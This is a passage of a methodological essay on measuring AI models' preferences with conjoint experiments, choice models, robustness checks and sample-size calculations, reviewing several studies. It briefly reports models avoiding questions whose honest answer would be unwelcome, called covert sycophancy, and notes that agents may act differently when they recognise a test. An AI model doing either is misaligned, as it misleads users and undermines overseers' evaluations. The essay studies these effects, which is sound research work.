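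If a language model answers with one token, halving the temperature doubles every coefficient, although the scores behind the choices have not changed. A researcher who ran one model at temperature 1 and another at 0.5 could wrongly conclude that the second had preferences twice as strong. Using the same temperature does not fully solve the problem, because choices may also vary with the model's written reasoning or with details of the menu that the fit leaves out. AMCEs have a similar weakness, since extra noise moves choice probabilities towards 50% and usually makes the effects smaller.

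The noise cancels out in the ratio of two coefficients from the same model. A researcher can therefore compare how much extra money two models would spend for a better rating, even if one chooses more erratically.

### What shopping agents respond to

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to AI agents that choose products in an online shop. Its mock shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 pages and randomised the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". The model had to explain its reasoning and pick one product that would suit a typical person.

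The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded, and fitted a logit model to between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each. The table shows how each estimated effect changes the chance of selection for a product that starts at 10%. The figures for row and price were calculated from the published coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
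|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price 10% higher | 9% | 9% | 8% |

Every effect in the table had the same direction across the models but differed in size. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column of products, Claude favoured the middle two, and Gemini leaned towards the third and fourth. Because the researchers assigned positions and tags at random, differences in product quality cannot explain these effects.

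GPT-4.1's coefficient for ratings was 8.3 and Claude's was 4.9, but Claude's could be lower because its choices were noisier, not because it gave ratings less weight. Dividing each model's rating coefficient by its price coefficient makes the models comparable. By this measure, GPT-4.1 gave ratings the most weight relative to price. A rating 0.1 higher would offset a price increase of 67% with GPT-4.1, about a third with Claude and about a quarter with Gemini.

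Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce their position bias. Position still affected their choices when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a text list of products, so the page layout was not the only cause. Telling the models to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row.

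The estimates can predict choices badly on a different kind of menu. In a separate test in the same study, Allouah and colleagues showed each model eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. With the coefficients from the main experiment, the logit model predicts that the better-rated listing is chosen 18% to 23% of the time, depending on the language model. Claude picked it in 71% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 85% and Gemini in all of them.

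The comparison was probably much easier for the models when nothing else differed. In the logit model, this would mean that the noise was smaller on these menus or that the rating carried more weight. Either way, a researcher cannot use the main experiment, in which the products varied, to predict how the models choose among nearly identical ones.

### Similar averages, different choices

When language models stand in for human participants in a conjoint experiment, their answers can reproduce some features of the human choices while getting individual choices wrong. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) document this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*. They repeated 13 experimental set-ups from six published political science studies on topics such as immigration, housing and female candidates. Five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash,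 answered as simulated people, each given the demographic traits of a real participant and the options that participant saw.

| What the researchers compared with the human data | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appeared among the chosen options | Close enough in all 13 set-ups for all five models |
| Which complete profiles the participants chose | Clear differences in three of the six studies for every model, and mixed results in others |
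| Individual participants' choices | Never close enough |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually the same, or near the required 70% agreement |
| Size of the AMCEs | Often wrong by more than 0.05 on average |

An error of 0.05 is large because a typical AMCE in human studies is about that size. In the study of climate agreements, the models got the directions of the effects right but their sizes badly wrong. They were even less reliable on how effects differed between groups of people.

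The success in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers measured the distance between the two sets of frequencies on a scale from 0 to 1 and required it to be below 0.3. Suppose people choose entirely by length, so 75% of the options they pick are short. An agent that chooses at random picks short options 50% of the time, but the distance is only 0.18, so it would pass the test despite ignoring length. The researchers also required a high correlation between the frequencies across all attribute levels. That requirement may also be easy to meet, because any level of a two-level attribute tends to appear more often than any level of a six-level one.

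The models' training data may have included the published results. Hung and colleagues argue that this should have helped the models match the human data, which makes the models' failures more telling. The researchers avoided expensive reasoning models, so newer systems may do better.

The most useful finding for research on models' own choices is that changing the model often shifted the estimated effects by more than sampling error could explain, while changing the temperature usually shifted them much less. An AMCE from one model therefore doesn't reliably predict another model's, even when both simulate the same people in the same experiment.

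### What thousands of tasks add

With one choice per run, the 95% confidence interval for the AMCE of a two-level attribute is about ±0.044 around the estimate with 1,000 runs and ±0.014 with 10,000. So 10,000 runs are enough to reliably distinguish the −0.05 in the earlier example from zero, but 1,000 are not.

Large samples are most useful for estimating interactions, such as whether shortness matters more for coding than for editing. The estimate is the difference between two AMCEs, each based on half the data, so it needs about four times as many tasks as a single AMCE for the same precision. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* that surveys of people often have too little data for this kind of analysis.

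If an attribute has more than two levels, the size of a conventional interaction depends on which level the researcher uses as the baseline. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* proposes an alternative measure, the average marginal interaction effect, whose relative size does not depend on the baseline.

Large samples also let a researcher go back and test specific pairs repeatedly. In the example with four kinds of task, 1,000 runs of each pair would show that the model chooses the short task 60% of the time in three kinds of pair and never in the fourth. The random design is a good way to find which attributes matter, and the researcher can then study the important combinations directly.

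#### Effects under different prompts

A researcher can repeat the experiment under many prompts and estimate a separate AMCE for each. The prompt is the same for both options in a pair, so it has no AMCE of its own, but it can change the attributes' effects. For example, a system prompt that stresses speed might make short tasks more attractive.

Suppose the researcher tries 20 prompts with 1,000 runs each and finds that the true AMCE of short varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the 20 are a random sample from a larger set of prompts, the standard error of the average AMCE for that set is about 0.034. Increasing the runs to 100,000 per prompt would barely change this, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 20 prompts. Using 80 prompts with 1,000 runs each would halve the standard error.

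If the researcher treated all 20,000 runs as independent draws from that larger set, the standard error would appear to be only about 0.005. In human studies, Hainmueller and colleagues group answers by person when they calculate standard errors, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Researchers who want to generalise beyond the prompts they tested should group runs by prompt for the same reason. Those describing a single prompt can treat fresh runs as independent.

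#### Correcting for inconsistent answers

People sometimes give a different answer when they see the same pair of options again, perhaps because they were careless. One correction for human data treats every such change as an error. Suppose a participant gives the wrong answer with probability τ, whatever the options. If P is the true probability of picking an option, the recorded probability is τ + (1 − 2τ)P, so every AMCE shrinks to 1 − 2τ times its true value.

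Repeating a task shows how often participants make errors. If they give the same answer both times in 82% of cases, the error rate τ is 0.1, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A measured AMCE of 0.20 would then correspond to a true AMCE of 0.20/(1 − 2τ) = 0.20/0.8 = 0.25.

This correction can be badly misleading when applied to a language model. In the earlier example, the model picks a short coding task over a long one in 60% of runs, so two runs agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the researcher treats the disagreement as error, τ is 0.4, and the corrected chance of picking the short task is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2, or 100%, even though no run contained a mistake. Researchers should use the correction only if they have separate evidence that the model misread the options or made an error when giving its answer.

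#### Stopping when the answer is clear

Checking the results as the runs come in and stopping once an effect looks significant produces many false findings. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated experiments in which no attribute had any effect and tested one AMCE after every ten participants, from the 100th to the 2,500th. A conventional test with a 5% error rate found a false effect at some point in about 35% of the experiments.

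The proposed solution is a running measure of the evidence against the hypothesis that there is no effect. The measure starts at 1. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks, so the researcher can stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20. For conjoint data the guarantee is approximate and improves with sample size, but in the simulations the rate of false findings stayed below 5%.

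The method gives wider confidence intervals than a conventional test of the same size, but stopping early can make up for this. In simulations with typical effects and sample sizes, often more than half of the experiments stopped early, and the average saving was often over a quarter of the planned sample. The researcher has to fix the method's settings before looking at any results.

For a language model, each fresh run can serve as a participant. If a run contains several tasks, the whole run counts as one participant, because its answers may depend on one another. The method controls false findings for one effect at a time, so a researcher who tests many effects needs a further correction. For example, eight attributes form 28 pairs, and testing one interaction per pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false findings on average if none of the interactions were real.

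## Checking that a measured preference holds in other wordings and tasks

A conjoint experiment measures a model's choices under one prompt and in one kind of task. To test whether a preference holds more widely, a researcher can change more and more of the test and see when the choices change. The table lists six checks, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same menu in fresh contexts | A strong preference between these options under this prompt |
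| Swap the order and labels of the options | Reading the original result as a preference for what an option contains |
| Reword the menu without changing the facts | A preference that depends only on the options |
| Change the setting, such as the model's role | A preference that the weights have under any instructions |
| Make the model carry out its choice | Using its hypothetical answers to predict which tasks it will take on |
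| Predict its choices in a different task | Using the fitted preferences outside the original test |

If a measured preference doesn't hold in another wording or task, researchers may only need to narrow the claim. For example, a model that prefers editing to coding only when it plays a journalist still has that preference in that role.

### Swapping the options and raising the stakes

An apparent mild preference may largely reflect the order in which the options are listed. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum 62% of the time overall, but 100% of the time when it was listed second and 23% when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 96% and 92% of the time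 in the two orders, so its preference held when the options were swapped.

Other prompts set a deadline for the money to arrive. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the same option in both orders for every pair of prompts with a ten-year deadline, but with a two-year deadline it always chose whichever option came first. A researcher who tested both orders only at ten years would have missed the order effect.

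An agent's choices should also change when something relevant to the preference changes. With no deadline, GPT-5.4 chose the later money 63% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it 94% of the time at both $100,000 and $500,000. Perhaps that model considered even $100,000 well worth waiting for, but an agent that always picks the larger number would choose in much the same way. Offering $21,000 in ten years would help distinguish between these explanations.

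### Rewording a game about sharing

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps the whole pot, so a purely selfish player would offer nothing. Most of the models often offered close to half.

The size of the pot had almost no effect on the offers, and a utility function that penalises unequal payoffs fitted them well. Most of the models had a stronger estimated aversion to inequality than is typical in people. From these results alone, a researcher could report that the models have a stable preference for fairness.

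The offers changed when Cook and colleagues described the game differently. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6% when it advised Player A, 29% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and 51% when the prompt described the two players from outside and asked it to act as A. An adviser might reasonably put A's interests first, but that doesn't explain the difference between the other two versions, because the model played A in both. Those two versions differ in more than grammar, though, because the direct version makes the user the other player.

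In another version, a currency trader chose what discount to offer an institutional buyer. The payoffs had the same structure as before, but most models moved towards offering nothing, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. This rules out a general dislike of unequal payoffs but not concern for other people, since an agent could want to share money with a person but not to give an institution a discount. To test whether the trading language or the type of buyer caused the change, a researcher could keep the trading language and make the buyer a private individual.

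The models' knowledge of economics may also explain part of the change. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly on the ground that people commonly accept such offers, although Player A loses nothing if the offer is refused in this game. It seems to have taken the argument from the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studied models in the ultimatum game itself and found that seemingly altruistic offers reflected the risk of refusal. A generous offer can therefore come from caution or from misapplied knowledge of economics. The models' written reasoning suggests that the trading version worked partly by making them less likely to draw on this literature.

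### Making models do the task they pick

The tests so far asked models about money they would never receive. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) similarly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues built on this work with 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, but they had each model start the task it chose. The model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its response and then began the work.

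To turn the choices into scores, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a score βᵢ. Their version adds a term α for position:

P(i over j, with i listed first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[βᵢ − βⱼ + α])).

The scores are in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring option, and a 600-point gap means that option wins 97% of the time.

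On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks more than 99% of the time. The correction removes the average position effect, but choices this lopsided contain little information about the tasks. Position effects also depended on the material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points when choosing between questions and the first by 196 when choosing between jobs.

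#### Tedious and creative tasks

In the first experiment, models usually preferred the shorter version of a job more strongly when the work was tedious, such as temperature conversion, than when it was creative. The longer version was always twice the length, and for most jobs the pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160.

The difference between tedious and creative jobs was larger in more capable models. The correlation between this difference and a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never did. With only nine models, the 0.58 could be due to chance.

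A model might also choose 80 conversions over 160 because it expects to make fewer mistakes. Unlike most of the creative jobs, the tedious ones have right and wrong answers, and the prompt told models not to show their working. Testing a dull job with no wrong answers, such as listing random words, would help to separate a dislike of tedium from a dislike of errors.

#### Questions and occupations

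For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues took 180 real questions in nine categories from Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. To create these, they let models write about anything they liked, then had a model invent questions that would prompt similar essays. Nearly all 20 models liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 scored ethical judgments and product recommendations well below average.

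The leisure questions were also the only ones among the 200 that a model had written, so the measured preference may be for model-written questions in general. The researchers asked for casual, messy wording, which makes this less likely. A better control would be to have a model write questions in the other nine categories too.

A further analysis used a larger set of questions to estimate the effects of 15 features. The table shows some of the scores as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise identical one without it.

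| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo points) | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |

Wang and colleagues call the second result covert sycophancy, because the models avoided unwelcome truths instead of flattering the user. But the researchers did not assign these features at random, as a conjoint experiment would. Questions with unwelcome answers may share other traits that the 15 features miss. The models themselves also labelled the features, and they often disagreed. A cleaner test would offer the models the same request for feedback on a poem, with either a good or a bad poem attached.

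The third experiment offered jobs from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic work in 44 occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work scored highest, and real estate lowest. The models agreed less about industries than about question categories, with a typical correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 compared with 0.79.

#### Coherence and capability

Cycles were rarer in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. Excluding the six models with the strongest position bias weakened it to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the GDPval jobs, excluding the seven most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero.

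Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That argument is reasonable for a user who will see each menu once, in one order. But the results are less convincing as evidence that capable models have better-ordered preferences, since less capable models may simply be more sensitive to position.

### Does doing the task give a choice consequences?

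Economists often let people keep what they choose, because answers about imaginary money can be careless or dishonest. Wang and colleagues argue that making a model do its chosen task serves the same purpose, but that asking a more vivid question would not. They point out that Gu, Wang and Han (2025) described a runaway trolley in detail and called the answers revealed preferences, although no model had reason to think it controlled a trolley.

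However, the comparison with people is incomplete. Paying people works because there is independent evidence that they want money. There is no such evidence that a model minds converting temperatures, and assuming that it does would presuppose the result. The work also doesn't take time that the model could have spent on something else. But the choice does determine what the model writes next, unlike an answer to a hypothetical question.

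A researcher can test whether requiring a model to do the task it chooses affects its choices, without settling what the model experiences. In one group of runs, the model would have to do the chosen task. In another, it would only say which task it preferred. If the choices differed between the groups, the requirement would have affected them. If they matched, either the hypothetical answers were already accurate or the requirement made no difference to the model. All three of Wang and colleagues' experiments required the model to do the work, so they cannot show how much the requirement mattered.

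The researcher should also check that the agent does the work it chooses. An agent that picks 160 conversions and stops after 40 has not accepted the longer job. Another approach is to offer a preferred outcome as a reward for better work. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman that tried this with models and found no reliable effect. But for a company that wants to know which jobs its agent will take on, the relevant choices are the ones the agent follows through on, whether or not it minds the work.

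### Task preferences in system cards

Anthropic has run similar tests on its own models and published the results in system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model. For the Claude 4 card, its researchers had Claude Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks. According to the LessWrong post *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, the strongest result was an aversion to harmful tasks. The model also weakly preferred easier tasks.

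A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, seems to differ on difficulty. Anthropic's card for it covers task preferences separately from tradeoffs that involve the model's welfare. The online summary *Task Preferences* describes a test with 3,600 synthetic tasks, in which Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. Mythos Preview was also the first model to show a significant preference for tasks that required more independent action. The two cards may have used different tasks, which could partly explain the difference between the models.

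Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did, so a preference measured in one model needs to be tested again in the next, even within the same family. Mythos 5 also repeatedly asked researchers to check its statements about itself against evidence from its internal states.

### Comparing choices with stated aims

Asking a model what it is trying to achieve is easier than inferring it from choices, but the answer may be wrong. Yamin, Tang and colleagues compared the two methods in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), using medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, a model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate context, the model estimated the probability that the patient was ill.

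These answers let the researchers estimate how the model weighs different errors. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of illness is 30%, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 1.5, so deferring is best. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing it falls to 0.4, making that the best option. Yamin and colleagues used a logit model to estimate the penalties that best explained each AI model's decisions, and also asked the AI model directly what penalties it would use.

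The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, predicted the model's decision. For the last column, the researchers added the model's earlier probability estimate to the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, with its own estimate in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
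| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The researchers scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they had used to estimate them, which gave those costs an advantage over the stated ones. Some models also deferred in nearly every case. A very low cost of deferring can reproduce that pattern, so the fit can reveal little about the other costs. Still, the stated costs predicted these models' decisions poorly. All four models are now out of date.

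The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. The fitted costs helped predict which instructions would be most useful. The improvement expected if a model fully adopted the new costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement.

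The same approach failed when the researchers supplied the true probability of illness and left the costs alone. The correlation between expected and actual improvements was −0.26. Adding the probability to the prompt was meant to correct the models' beliefs, but it also changed their apparent preferences, raising the implied cost of deferring.

### Predicting choices in another task

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether standard measures of preferences predict what models do in games. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B ten established tests and five new ones, most of which asked how to divide money or how much to give up for the environment. The same models then played three games with a scripted partner, whose strategy the prompt disclosed:

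- In the public goods game, a contribution costs the player more than it returns to them, but raises the two players' total earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them.
- In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can run out.

Abels and colleagues described preferences in both settings with one utility function. Let X be the model's own money, Y its partner's money and E the outcome for the environment. Up to a scale factor,

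U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE.

Here, a is the weight on the partner's money relative to the model's own, q is the dislike of inequality, and v is the weight on the environment. The weights satisfy m + |q| + v = 1. The researchers also estimated how far each model planned ahead, how consistently it chose, and whether it tended to repeat itself, so that they would not mistake poor planning for selfishness.

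With no persona in the prompt, *a* was about one half for all three models in the standard tests, which means that they valued both players' money about equally. In every game, however, *a* was close to zero, which means that they gave the partner's money almost no weight. Suppose that contributing one token returns 0.4 tokens to the player and gives the partner 0.8. A player who values both incomes equally contributes, because the partner gains 0.8 tokens and the player loses only 0.6, while a player who counts only their own money keeps the token.

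The models also gave the environment less weight in the games. The researchers used the standard tests to predict choices in the final round, where there is no future to plan for, and consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves, so poor planning cannot explain the whole gap.

Predictions from one game to another worked better. For this part, the researchers gave the models 23 personas with different priorities. They fitted the utility function and the decision-making tendencies in one game, then used them unchanged to make predictions in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that used the persona's intended priorities and assumed perfect play. Estimates from different games also generally agreed more closely with one another than with estimates from the standard tests, especially on the environment and the weight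 given to money.

The personas probably explain much of this success. A model told to care only about the environment has the same instruction in every game, so its choices should be somewhat consistent across games. Even so, that persona's estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The games are also more like one another than like a questionnaire, since they all involve tokens, rounds and a partner. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game, so the agreement between games might not hold if the games were reworded.

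### How a model can pass one batch and fail across tasks

The menus in a batch usually share a wording, a role and a type of outcome, and only the numbers change. A model can pass every consistency test by applying one rule throughout a batch, and still apply a different rule to the next batch. GPT-5 with high reasoning did something like this in the medical study. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, all its decisions fitted a single set of costs, but a different set best explained its decisions without the estimate.

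Suppose an agent has 24 points to spend on money for itself and money for another person. The agent always buys the same amount for both when the prompt describes sharing, but keeps everything when the prompt describes trading. Each rule satisfies GARP on any number of budgets, so the agent has a CCEI of 1 under each prompt even though its choices differ between them.

| Wording | Points per dollar (self, other) | Dollars chosen (self, other) | Cost of the other choice |
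|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | (2, 4) | (4, 4) | 16 |
| Trading | (3, 2) | (8, 0) | 20 |

In each case, the agent had enough points to make the other choice and have some left over, so the two choices contradict each other. Together they have a CCEI of 20/24, or 0.83. A researcher can therefore spread the budgets over several wordings and calculate the CCEI for each wording separately and for all the choices together. If only the combined score is low, no single utility function over the amounts of money explains the agent's behaviour, although one that distinguishes gifts from trades still might.

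Batches with different kinds of outcome are harder to combine. Cook and colleagues also ran a job-search task, in which a model could collect a daily unemployment benefit or accept a permanent wage. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no degree of patience can justify. The same models' offers in the dictator game mostly fitted a simple utility function, but we can't derive from that function how they should treat wages.

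Where the outcomes do overlap, the researcher can fit preferences in one task and use them to predict choices in another, as Abels and colleagues did. The researcher then needs to compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of always guessing the most common answer, and with that of preferences fitted in the new task itself. If the predictions are right 58% of the time, guessing would be right 55% of the time, and preferences fitted in the new task would be right 90% of the time, then the original preferences barely help predict choices in the new task.

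## Choosing a design and stating what it supports

Before running an experiment on preferences, a researcher should write down the claim they hope to publish. "This agent ranks editing above coding and coding above translation" describes how one agent's choices relate to each other, so the researcher needs that agent's choices from several menus. "A higher price makes agents buy less often" compares two averages, so one choice per agent is enough if the researcher assigns the prices at random.

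### From the claim to the design

The researcher can get from that sentence to a design in five steps:

1. Name the subject, such as the weights under one system prompt, a persona, or an agent with a saved memory.
2. Check whether the claim connects the subject's choices from different menus. Claims that it ranks options, chooses consistently or is indifferent all do, so they need several menus from the same subject. A claim about an average effect needs only random assignment.
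3. Find out whether the subject can start every menu from the same state, in a fresh context or as a restored copy.
4. Decide which wordings, models and tasks the claim should cover, and sample from all of them.
5. Fix the number of runs and the main comparisons before collecting any data.

For the last step, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons, and using a correction such as Holm's procedure if there are several. With three comparisons, Holm's procedure tests the smallest p-value against 1.67%, the next against 2.5% and the largest against 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

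With a language model, the same data can support both kinds of claim. If a researcher randomly assigns 1,200 fresh runs to three menus, the data show both the average effect of changing the menu and whether the model's choice probabilities are consistent with one another.

### What changes from experiments on people

Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental Methods*, compare the two designs for economists. A within-subject design does not rely on random assignment to make groups comparable, and it usually needs fewer people. It also matches economic theory, which tends to describe one buyer facing a new price rather than two buyers facing different prices. But people may react to the comparison itself or to what they think the experimenter wants.

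List cites simulations in which a between-subject design sometimes needed four to eight times as many subjects as a within-subject design to reach the same statistical power. He also notes that people who see both conditions generally behave more rationally. Yet 41 of the 58 studies in a survey of two volumes of the journal *Experimental Economics* used a between-subject design.

List's advice depends on how subjects experience the change of condition. In an overt design they notice it, as in the experiment on the car salesman's lie. In an epochal design, a long gap lets the first condition fade, but other things may change in the meantime. In one such study, customers of a grocery delivery website paid about €16 per tonne to offset carbon emissions, but gave an average of €200 in a hypothetical survey 10 to 11 months later. In a stealth design, such as the one with the sports card dealers,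 subjects do not notice that anything has changed, and List recommends this design whenever it is possible.

A fresh context serves the same purpose more completely and requires no wait between menus. By List's criteria, researchers should therefore give an agent several menus whenever they can reset it. The table shows how the usual arguments change.

| Argument about people | For a language model |
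|---|---|
| Fatigue and practice affect later answers | Fresh runs rule out both, but long conversations do not |
| Another question costs less than another person | A fresh run costs about the same whether its menu is new or repeated |
| Pairing removes lasting differences between people | Fresh runs under one prompt have no lasting differences, but pairing by wording, persona or saved memory can help |
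| A long gap lets the first condition fade | A reset removes it at once, while text in a stored memory may never fade |
| People drop out between conditions | Runs can produce invalid answers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model |

Trials cost much less to run with AI agents than with people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. Its human comparison had 1,500 trials, from 30 people who made 50 choices each.

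### When one menu per agent is the honest choice

Some agents can give only one useful choice, sometimes because its consequences can't be undone, as when an agent signs a contract or spends a customer's money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded people's goods in four parallel versions of a marketplace, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

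A person's goods can change hands only once, so a single real market can compare the two models only by assigning them to different people. The extra versions of the market let the researchers see how the same person fared with each model. But the other traders' agents also made new choices in each version, so a difference in one person's results could come from those choices rather than from the person's own model.

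A second reason is that the researcher cannot clear or copy the agent's memory. Replacing the model is not a substitute for clearing the memory. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.1 on a web shopping task when it worked from its own history, but 28.7 when it took over the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Summarising that history before the handover raised the score only to 37.0. These scores measure performance, not preference, but they show that an inherited history can greatly affect what a new model does.

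An agent that remembers its first menu may also guess the purpose of the study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent favours its developer's products, and offers it the same two products twice with the brand names swapped. The second menu makes the purpose fairly obvious. This is a good reason to stop after one menu, unless the researcher can present the second in a fresh context.

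Sometimes a researcher has only a company's records, with one decision from each deployment. If the company assigned prices or offers at random, the researcher can use the records to estimate their average effect on the agents' choices. Otherwise, the records show only that agents facing different prices chose differently, possibly because the agents worked for different customers.

Finally, the claim may be about a population of deployments, such as how thousands of customers' agents would respond to a delivery fee. Random assignment is then the natural design, even if the researcher could reset every agent. This design assumes that one agent's condition does not affect another's result. List includes this assumption among the basic requirements of any experiment, but it can easily fail in a marketplace. If agents using a stronger model get better deals at the expense of the rest, their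 advantage in a mixed market does not show what would happen if every agent used that model.

### When it is an evasion

Giving 500 personas one menu each can estimate an average across personas, but it cannot support a claim about any persona's consistency, even if the averages form a neat ranking. To test consistency, a researcher could use the same number of runs to give 20 personas 25 menus each. That design is worse for estimating the average because it covers fewer personas.

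Carryover from earlier choices is not a good reason to avoid testing one agent repeatedly when each choice can start in a fresh context. A purchase being final is not a good reason either, if the researcher could connect copies of the agent to a test shop. The agent might behave differently if it recognises the test, but the researcher can check this by comparing its first choices in the test shop with real ones.

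A researcher who gives each agent only one menu should say what prevented them from giving more. If nothing did, they should either give more menus or drop any claim about individual agents.

### How many runs and how many prompts

To compare two choice rates p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

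For 50% and 60%, this gives about 385 runs per group. The number falls to about 90 for 50% and 70%, and rises to about 1,560 for 50% and 55%. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this kind of calculation.

If a claim is about one prompt, all 385 runs in a group can use that prompt, each in a fresh context. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns against treating such runs as separate participants, because that overstates how much they show beyond that prompt.

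For a claim about wordings in general, the researcher has to allow for the similarity of answers to the same wording. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of runs per wording, and ρ is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between wordings. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the researcher runs 10 wordings 40 times each. The design effect is 4.9, so the 400 runs are as informative as about 82 independent ones. More runs with the same 10 wordings could not raise that number above 100.

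*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) ran every trial in a separate session, which prevented carryover, and collected 60 answers per model in each condition. But the answers came from only six scenarios, each repeated ten times. If ρ were 0.3, those 60 answers would provide about as much information about scenarios in general as 16 independent ones.

The correction can make a large difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

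*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a researcher who runs each wording only once may mistake the randomness of a single answer for an effect of the prompt. The researcher therefore needs several wordings and several runs of each.

List, Sadoff and Wagner (2011) show how to divide the budget between them. The best number of runs per wording is

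m = (σ_within / σ_between) × √(cost of a new wording / cost of a run),

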